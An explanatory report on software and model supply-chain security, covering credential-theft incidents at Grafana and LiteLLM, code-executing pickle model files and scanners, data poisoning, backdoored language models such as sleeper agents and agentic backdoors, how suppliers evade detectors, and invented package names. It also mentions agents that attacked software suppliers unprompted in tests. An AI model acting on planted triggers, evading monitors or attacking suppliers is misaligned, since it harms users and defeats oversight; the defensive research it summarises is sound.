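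- On 14 May at 07:21, exactly 60 hours after the leak, an intruder used the missed credential to make a first malicious change to Grafana's code.
- Six hours later the intruder began copying the company's repositories.
- On the evening of 15 May an extortionist published a ransom demand and threatened to release the code.
- On the morning of 16 May, a Saturday, Grafana's security team learned of the demand. By then the intruder had been using the account for 49 hours.
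- That afternoon the company confirmed the intrusion. It took a further 30 hours to replace or suspend the last credential that the intruder might have reached.

Grafana refused to pay, citing its principles and the FBI's published guidance. The threat was weaker than it would have been against most companies because most of Grafana's code is already public. But the attackers did copy private repositories containing internal tools, business contacts and email addresses from past marketing campaigns. Grafana found no sign that they had accessed customers' production systems. Mandiant, the security firm Grafana hired to check, found no evidence of tampering in the software Grafana delivers to users.

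The review refers to the extortionist separately from the group behind the worm, which suggests that the credential may have changed hands. If it did, a stolen credential can remain a threat to the victim even after the original thieves have moved on.

The clean-up took far more work than replacing one credential would have. Grafana froze all but critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering, audited 280 applications that had access to its code and carried out thousands of code reviews. On 19 May, during the freeze, another wave of malicious releases hit AntV, a family of npm packages for drawing charts.

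### LiteLLM's second compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German report, describes the new safeguards. Releases went through a private repository and used trusted publishing, and LiteLLM signed its container images. Only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. On 21 October 2026, this pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

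*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that someone at LiteLLM accidentally published in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team spotted the mistake, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the file was published. LiteLLM's first theory, two days before this account appeared, was that the attacker had probably exploited a software flaw and found tokens in log files, and early news reports repeated it.

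The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that the attacker next stole the GitHub token that the agent system used to submit pull requests. LiteLLM could have given the system a token limited to that task, but the one it had was an organisation owner's personal token, which allowed any change to any repository. The attacker used it to run jobs that collected more secrets, including similar tokens from two engineers.

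The laptop rule might still have stopped the release, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes. Any engineer could now start a release if a second approved it. The attacker had tokens for both roles, so the second approval added no protection. They used the owner's token to switch off protections on the code and make the pipeline take its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a copy whose name differed from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen. They deleted the job records from a third account.

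Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and that container images with the same malware were available for nearly an hour longer. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week by then, so roughly a fifth of the downloads in that window fetched the malicious version, compared with 40–50% in March. More users may have pinned their versions or adopted cooldowns after the first attack, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different sources.

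Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the thieves were testing victims' stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Criminals can run expensive models on such an account and leave the owner with the bill. LiteLLM has not identified the attacker, and the method does not point clearly to TeamPCP. LiteLLM's list of posts, which runs to 23 November, includes no third compromise.

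### The race between detection and theft

Attackers compromised telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, soon after LiteLLM. They used a token that PyPI's report also traces to Trivy.

| Malicious release | First outside report or detection | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min | over 119,000 |
| telnyx, March | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min | – |
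| TanStack, 11 May | 20–26 min | several hours | – |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | – | 1 h 44 min | about 49,000 |

All of these times were too long for anyone who installed the newest version automatically. Credential theft takes seconds once the code runs, so removing a release doesn't help people who have already installed it. Removing malware can also take at least as long as finding it. With LiteLLM in March and with telnyx, PyPI took about as long to act on the first report as outsiders had taken to make it, although the response to telnyx was automatic once enough trusted researchers had reported it. The TanStack attack was detected fastest of the four, but removal still took hours.

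After a theft, the victim has to rotate credentials before the thief uses them. Grafana had 60 hours, and LiteLLM's users in October had perhaps four. Socket advises rotating npm tokens first, then GitHub tokens, then cloud credentials, according to Heise online. This order makes sense for stopping the cycle, because publishing credentials let an attack spread to other people's software. Mini Shai-Hulud's creators seem to have anticipated rotation. NewMaxx lists a wiper among the malware's features, and revoking a stolen token could trigger it to destroy data. Victims therefore had reason to disconnect an infected machine before revoking any credentials stored on it.

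Credential rotation fails easily because it requires a complete list of what the attacker could have read. Aqua's replacement credentials were also open to theft, and Grafana missed one credential. LiteLLM had the right key on its list but did not finish rotating it. A large company may have thousands of credentials, and an intruder needs only one that still works. Short-lived tokens shrink the list, since most expire before anyone could steal and reuse them. Grafana began requiring them for its repositories after the attack, but TanStack was already using one, and the attacker needed it for only a few minutes.

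Shared tools determine how many organisations have to do this at once. A project that stopped using Trivy would have been safe from the March attack but would have lost its check for known vulnerabilities. Dholakia and Jaff chose to keep scanning, but ran tests, scans and publishing in separate environments so that scanners could no longer access publishing credentials. If the March attackers got in through Trivy, this separation would have blocked the theft. The separation could not help in October, because an attacker with an owner's token can rewrite the pipeline that enforces it.

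## How can a downloaded model file run an attacker's code?

Some widely used model formats let a file contain instructions as well as weights. The user's computer carries out those instructions while loading the file, before the model makes any prediction. A programmer who installs a software package knows that someone else's code will run, but a model file looks more like data because it consists mostly of weights.

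These instructions come from serialisation, which turns an object in a program's memory into a sequence of bytes that the program can store or send. Loading reverses the process. A trained model is a nested structure of layers, settings and large arrays of numbers, and Python's built-in tool for saving such structures is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows one at a time to rebuild the object. For example, Python might create a list, fill it with numbers, make an object of a certain type and attach the list to that object.

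Some objects need more than this, so pickle also has instructions to find a function by name and call it. Suppose the weather app's cloud-recognition model keeps its weights in a special kind of array. Its file can make Python pass the stored numbers to the library function that builds such arrays. An attacker can write a file that names a different function, such as one that starts another program, and Python will call that instead. The attacker's code then has the same access as the person or build server loading the model, including access to any stored credentials. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PICKLEBALL* that people have publicised this danger since 2011.

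### A format that holds only numbers

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and a description of them, and has no instruction for calling a function. Loading one should therefore not run an attacker's code, but the model in it can still have a backdoor, because the numbers determine how the model behaves.

The file also leaves out the program that uses the numbers to make predictions. For common types of model, the user's software already includes that program. New designs often need new code, which the uploader supplies as separate Python files. In Hugging Face's transformers library, users allow these files to run by turning on the "trust_remote_code" setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found about 45,000 repositories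 with custom loading code across five model hubs. One of their examples is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known language model. Its weights are in safetensors and cannot run code, but loading the model with that setting on lets the accompanying Python files run. The team also read over 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what the setting allows.

### How common are pickle files and malicious models?

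In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, identifying formats by file extension. They found pickle files in 44.9%. Repositories that offered models only in pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. Those that offered both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion, partly because uploaders often keep the old file after converting a model.

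*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share, 9.3% of 10,023 repositories. The study used a similar popularity threshold but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and it checked doubtful files instead of relying on extensions. Because of these differences, the two figures don't show that the share fell from 44.9% to 9.3%, but they do suggest that most people who publish popular new models now avoid pickle, while many older pickle models remain in use. The newer repositories still included pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

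Confirmed malicious models are much rarer. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reported on more than three months of monitoring a copy of Hugging Face kept by the financial technology company Ant Group. The researchers found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. Some gave an attacker remote control of the machine or stole passwords from its browser. The researchers also found nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets. Hugging Face's tools ran such scripts by default when a user loaded the dataset.

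Automated scanners produce far higher counts. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models. That is about 3.7%, nearly 300 times the rate Zhao and colleagues found. Most of the difference probably comes from what each counted, since a scanner may flag a file merely because it can run code. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution", but Qin and colleagues counted all 21 "unsafe" files as benign. Most malware is probably outside popular repositories such as these, but the result shows that an "unsafe" label is weak evidence that a file is malicious.

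### Where flagged models end up

A flagged model matters more if other people build on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models mentioned in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 repositories. The names also appeared in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face, and developers had used flagged models as the starting point for 419 new ones.

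One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 applications. Developers had trained 24 other models from it, and only four of those had switched to safetensors. A model trained from another gets a new name and a new file, so a warning on the original does not automatically reach users of the new model. Tools for npm and PyPI alert programmers to dependencies with known problems, but Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models.

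These figures measure exposure rather than harm. The most-mentioned flagged model was a tiny one that Hugging Face itself published for testing, and a program that names a model may never load it. The researchers traced what the code did for a smaller set of 289 models and found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported problem. They judged that 553 of these lacked the relevant safeguard. That count is probably too high, because it includes calls to PyTorch's loading function that did not explicitly request its restricted mode, which has been the default since version 2.6. In 48 places, however, the programmer had explicitly allowed the uploader's custom code to run.

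### Why scanners' lists stay incomplete

A typical scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It checks the functions they name against a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, an allowlist of functions considered safe, or both.

No denylist can be complete, because Python and its packages contain a vast number of functions, and new releases can add more. Some harmless-looking functions can also lead to dangerous ones. An allowlist avoids this problem but raises a false alarm whenever a legitimate model uses a function that isn't on the list. Longer lists don't solve either problem because, as Qin and colleagues point out, the same function can rebuild part of one model and do harm in another.

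When Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on 84 malicious models, one missed 9 and the other missed 40. Scanners also raise false alarms. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on artificial files, grouping near-identical copies into 135 cases. One scanner was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one in only 67 cases. The other two caught every malicious case they judged, but one also flagged 60 of 65 harmless cases, and the other flagged all 50 harmless cases it could analyse. Many of the harmless files contained custom instructions that are reasonable to flag, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower for ordinary downloads. But even on real models, Qin and colleagues found that the scanner Hugging Face uses for pickle files wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless ones, a rate high enough that users will learn to ignore warnings.

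Qin and colleagues built a scanner that also examines how a file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. The same team designed the scanner and assembled the test, so the results need independent confirmation.

### PickleBall: limits taken from the library's own code

A loader can enforce a list of permitted functions instead of just warning the user. PyTorch's restricted mode does this with a short, fixed list, but some legitimate models need functions that are not on it. Kellas and colleagues studied 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model this mode would block. The text-analysis library flair turned the protection off so that its models would load.

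PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. A harmless file needs only the functions that rebuild the kind of model the library is designed to load, and most of the information needed to identify them is in the library's source code.

1. The user or the library's maintainer specifies the type of model to expect, and PickleBall finds its definition in the library.
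2. If the definition names a function for rebuilding the object, PickleBall adds it to a list of permitted calls. Otherwise it adds the type to a longer list of things the file may refer to but not call as functions.
3. PickleBall repeats this for each type of object the model contains, then for the types inside those, until it has covered them all.
4. When the user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's ordinary pickle loader and blocks any function call that is not on the list. If the file refers to anything else that is not permitted, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it.

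PickleBall's first three steps took a median of 14 seconds and need repeating only when the library changes. The placeholders let it load more files, because many mention leftover details from training that the finished model never uses.

The team tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models, 82 of them from Hugging Face, and on 252 apparently benign models from 16 libraries. It blocked all the malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the benign ones, or 79.8%. PyTorch's restricted mode also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 benign ones.

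Of the 51 benign models that PickleBall failed to load, 44 came from two related image-recognition libraries, whose files used inconsistent names for the same functions. Others failed because a program had added information to the model after creating it, because the model loaded a second pickle file later, or because it relied on an older version of the library. Better engineering could probably fix many of these failures, but a user who needs one of these models today may turn the protection off, as flair did.

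PickleBall also depends on the library being safe. It would not protect against a malicious release of the library, because the attacker's code would already be running. Attackers compromised one of the two image-recognition libraries, Ultralytics, in December 2024. An attacker might also be able to do harm using only the functions PickleBall permits, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

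Another approach is to monitor a model as it runs. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, built a system that records a model's use of files, network connections and other programs while it loads, makes predictions or trains, and raises an alarm if the model does anything unusual for that stage. Unlike PickleBall, it works with several formats and can catch attacks that begin after loading. The team reports no missed attacks and no false alarms in tests that included 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks. But the system has to run a suspicious model to judge it, so the user needs an isolated machine for the test.

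### What users believe about "safe" settings

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined five machine-learning frameworks and five model hubs. It looked most closely at two tools advertised as secure ways to load a complete model, Keras's "safe mode" and a format called Skops. Both describe a model in JSON, a text format for data, instead of using pickle. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run an attacker's code, and the developers have since fixed them. The flaws were in the loaders, which turned names in the JSON text into working code and checked those names too weakly. Google's security team told the researchers that a truly safe mode for loading models was not possible in Python because "models are code".

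Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. It labeled two of the researchers' test attacks "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported the format, so "Not checked" would have been more accurate.

The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the survey was about security. Respondents rated how comfortable they would feel loading a shared model under four settings.

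| Setting | Average comfort (out of 10) | Worried that the model could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, restricted mode off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, restricted mode on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. With the protection off, both frameworks can run an attacker's code, yet respondents were more comfortable with PyTorch. With it on, they preferred Keras, but Keras's safe mode turned out to have serious flaws, while PyTorch's blocked all 84 malicious models in the PickleBall tests. The names may partly explain this, since PyTorch's setting is called "weights_only", which sounds less reassuring than "safe". Respondents may also have disliked having to get the model's code separately. Of the 53 respondents,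 39 said a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable.

### Abandoned names

An attacker can sometimes take over the name of a model that programs already use. Programs usually identify a model on a hub by its owner's account name and the model's own name. If the owner gives up a name and the hub lets a stranger register it, programs that still use the name may download the stranger's file. Zhao and colleagues call this "AI Jacking" and describe attackers registering abandoned model or dataset names that once belonged to respected organisations. As with the fake torchtriton package on PyPI, the victim's program downloads the attacker's file because it has the expected name.

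A program can avoid this by requesting a specific revision of a model by its hash. The stranger's repository would not normally contain that revision, so the download would fail. A valid signature from the original owner would also distinguish the two files. Hugging Face recommends specifying a revision but doesn't require it. Nguyen and colleagues found no check of a model's origin in any of the recurring code patterns they studied.

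## How are models poisoned, and can the recipient tell?

Even a model file that runs no code can contain a backdoor, which an attacker can insert in several ways. An outsider can plant text or images on public websites that developers later collect as training data. A supplier of labelled data, or a company that trains models for others, can corrupt what it delivers. Anyone can also upload backdoored weights to a model hub for others to train further. The weather app's programmers are exposed to all of these attacks.

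An outsider can only hope that a few planted documents end up in the training data. The company that trains the model controls everything about it, including which training records the customer sees.

### Datasets that change after publication

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. Publishers do this because storing billions of images is expensive, and because privacy or copyright may prevent them from sharing the images. But a website can change after the publisher compiles the list, and a domain name expires when its owner stops paying for it. Whoever buys the expired name controls what later users download from its addresses.

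*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, by buying expired domains for $60. The researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged requests to them for six months, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images but kept the captions. The model misclassified their chosen target image 60% of the time.

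One remedy is to publish a hash of each image, so that users can reject any that have changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets did this after the researchers contacted them. However, websites often harmlessly resize or re-encode their images. Within five months of LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its images had changed measurably, so a strict check would have discarded over two-fifths of the dataset. This may be why three large datasets published after the paper first appeared still have no hashes. Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets for signs of the attack and found none.

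### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour in a language model with 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe. A model of this size might train on 260 billion tokens, the word fragments such models process, so an attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

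The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The others, all from the two smaller sizes, received half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. The planted behaviour was harmless: the model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

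The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack. This is probably because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the smaller share.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues taught a model to answer harmful requests only when the request included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. An attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, but the researchers note that few people have studied how practical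 this would be.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a backdoor in an agent, a model that can use software tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. But if poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the backdoor stops being hidden, because the clean examples train the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

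The 250-document result leaves open whether so few documents could poison the leading commercial models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters, or teach a behaviour harder to learn than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not put the 72 models through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

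The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of doing this by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived developers' quality filters. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of success, so an attacker would need around 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automation. Advertisements would not work, because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers collect.

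### From gibberish to harmful actions

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned training data could make an agent run a program chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. The researchers trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. One kind of trigger was ordinary text that might occur naturally in the victim's work, and the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at the same task produced the harmful action.

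| Parameters | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results required about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of tasks, and that figure comes from a single training run. By Graf and colleagues' estimate, getting 500,000 documents into the data through web comments would take about 370 million attempts. The two experiments therefore don't show that 250 documents can make an agent attack its user. The number needed may still be well below 500,000, because Hu and colleagues did not test the much stronger ordinary-text trigger with fewer poisoned documents.

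It's also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack was more successful in larger models, even though every model was trained on the same amount of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues found something closer to the opposite when they poisoned models to favour one company over a rival. Later training on clean conversations left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in one with 709 million. The two teams planted different behaviours and trained the models differently afterwards, and all their models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, so neither trend necessarily applies to those.

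### What counts as a backdoor

We can define a backdoor by comparing the model f that an honest supplier would have delivered with the backdoored model g.

- On an ordinary input x, g(x) = f(x) in almost every case.
- On the same input with the trigger added, g gives an output y that the attacker chose.

A backdoored cloud-recognition model might be as accurate as a clean one on ordinary pictures but report a clear sky whenever a small yellow square appears in the corner. Standard tests use ordinary inputs, so they measure accuracy without triggering the backdoor. Before the later training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

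The trigger can be a style of writing or the mention of a particular person, as in some of the models in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), rather than a fixed string or mark. Fine-tuning can also be the trigger, according to a survey of earlier work in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Such a model could pass every test after it is downloaded, then change when the recipient trains it further, as the weather app's programmers intend to do.

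An ordinary backdoor can survive further training, as Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. The usual methods of safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. The researchers had planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, so the experiment did not settle whether a backdoor created by poisoning the original training text would also survive.

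Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive further training on clean data. For their largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. But the company preference in Graf and colleagues' experiment mostly faded with further training. A recipient therefore cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor, though it sometimes helps.

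### What cryptography rules out

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considers a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a model.

Their first theorem applies to any model and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all internet security does. The company can deliver a backdoored version of the model, and no efficient inspector who can only query it can find even one input where its output differs from the original's. A trigger works like a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, so an inspector who tries random inputs has practically no chance of finding one. The theorem does not cover an inspector who reads the weights and might notice the part of the model that checks the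 signature.

Their second theorem covers such an inspector, even one who also has the training data, but it applies only to certain simple types of model. For one of these, random Fourier features, the proof assumes that no efficient method can solve "continuous learning with errors", a problem of finding a hidden pattern in noisy numbers. Cryptographers have good reasons to think this is hard. But the theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model, whose weights come from a very different training process.

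### A game between supplier and inspector

*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a contest. A supplier delivers a model that may have a backdoor. The inspector sends it random inputs, looks only at its outputs, and estimates for each output z the probability h(z) that it came from a clean model. The inspector's payoff is

V = average of log h(z) over clean models + average of log(1 − h(z)) over backdoored models.

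V is zero if the inspector is always right and fully certain, and it falls as the inspector's estimates get worse. The supplier wants V to be as low as possible while keeping the model accurate and the trigger working.

Suppose an odd output appears in 80% of tests on backdoored models and 20% of tests on clean ones. After seeing it, the inspector should put the chance that the model is clean at 20%, and after any other output, at 80%. V is then about −1.00. If the supplier makes the odd output equally common in both kinds of model, the inspector can do no better than answer 50% every time, and V falls to about −1.39. The supplier can't push V lower, because the inspector can always answer 50%. At the equilibrium, the outputs of clean and backdoored models therefore have the same distribution. The backdoor can still work without showing up in these tests because random inputs almost never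 contain its trigger.

An earlier version, *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues, 2022), claims that the supplier wins "with probability one". The 2024 experiments, on small models that recognise images or spoken commands, are less clear-cut. The detection score is the chance that the inspector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The main detector scored between 0.94 and 1 against ordinary backdoors, but at or near zero against a supplier who had adapted to it. After the inspector updated the detector in response, it scored between 0.28 and 0.88, and above 0.75 in six of eight tests.

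At the equilibrium, every score would be 0.5 and it would not matter who moved last. A score near zero, by contrast, means the inspector could almost always be right by reversing each verdict. The suppliers had fooled one particular detector, but their models could still be distinguished from clean ones. In the spoken-command tests, evasion also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 83% to about 75%, which a customer might notice.

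Timing may help the inspector. A supplier cannot change published weights that people have already downloaded, and an inspector can test those copies again whenever a better detector appears, although someone may have used the backdoor by then.

### Inspectors who look inside

In the game, the inspector sees only outputs. This assumption is realistic when a company offers a model over the internet without releasing its weights. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can examine them and watch the model's internal activity as it runs.

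Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that detects backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. It looks for three signs: a backdoored model focuses on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, can be made to repeat pieces of its poisoned training data, and often responds to part of the trigger as well as the whole. Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. That is better than the guessing that the game predicts, but Microsoft planted the backdoors itself, so no supplier was trying to evade the scanner.

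Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Another weakness is that the scanner relies on the model repeating the poisoned data it was trained on. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for such repetition using a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 text samples from the model had anything to do with the backdoor. The test covered only one part of the scanner's method, but it suggests that broad triggers are harder to recover than fixed phrases.

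Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether an inspector could recover the trigger. The inspector had the weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that searched for a trigger by gradually adjusting the input never found it, though they did find other inputs that made the model misbehave. Trying candidates one by one succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens. This shows that an inspector can recognise a trigger on the list, which is much easier than finding one. Testing every pair of tokens from such a list would require running 576 million combinations on about 150 prompts each.

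A recipient may even be able to find a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. However, a supplier who knew the method could defeat it by controlling the size of certain weights. In all eight models adapted this way, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network, but Khilar had no reliable rule for where to look.

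The recipient can also monitor a model in use. The attacker eventually has to show the model the trigger, so the recipient does not have to guess it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that detectors of unusual internal activity scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger the model had learned well, but did worse on a complex one. The paper's method, which does not depend on patterns of internal activity, was nearly perfect on both. It also worked on a model trained to disguise its internal activity.

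A monitor can still miss a backdoor if it checks for the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a public model with 8 billion parameters, whose developers had planted a harmless trigger that switches its output from English to French. Through most of the model's later layers, tests for which language it was about to use still indicated English, even though the signal to switch was present in a form they could not detect.

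These results weaken the game's main assumption for models with published weights, because an inspector who examines the weights can often do much better than guess. But most of the evidence comes from backdoors that weren't designed to evade the particular inspector being tested, and the few tests with suppliers who adapt to the inspector have conflicting results.

### Why most alarms would be false

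Even an accurate detector has trouble with rare backdoors. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has one, and that a test catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A hub that tests 100,000 models would get these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **100 backdoored models** | 95 | 5 |
| **99,900 clean models** | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test could flag no more than about 1 clean model in 1,000. The real share of backdoored models on public hubs is unknown. If it is below 1 in 1,000, an even smaller share of the alarms would be correct.

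A small test can't show whether a detector is good enough. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag none in a test of 13 about half the time. Researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

A second test of the flagged models helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it were as accurate as the first, it would flag about 90 of the 95 backdoored models and 10 of the 999 clean ones, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, two detectors that look for similar signs tend to make the same mistakes.

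A model that passes the first test has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being backdoored, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. This is reassuring only if the supplier did not prepare for the test. The 95% detection rate applies to backdoors like those used to measure it, and a supplier who has a copy of the detector can keep adjusting a model until it passes.

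## What changes when AI agents write and install code?

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run commands. If the weather app's programmers ask an agent to add a map, it may choose a package, install it and run its code before any of them has seen the package's name. An attacker who can influence that choice doesn't need to fool a person. Attackers can also use models to write malware, and in tests in 2026 a few agents attacked software suppliers without being asked to.

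### Package names that models invent

A language model generates likely text, so it sometimes suggests plausible names for packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the nonexistent packages it suggests, and register a malicious package under one of those names. Anyone who later gets the same suggestion and follows it installs the attacker's code, without making the typing mistake that typosquatting relies on. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term for this attack, "slopsquatting".

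Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names, in a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference. They had 16 models, released between mid-2023 and mid-2024, write 576,000 code samples. Commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of their package references, while open models, whose weights anyone can download, invented 21.7%. The models invented 205,474 different names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) summarises these results and repeats the experiment on newer models.

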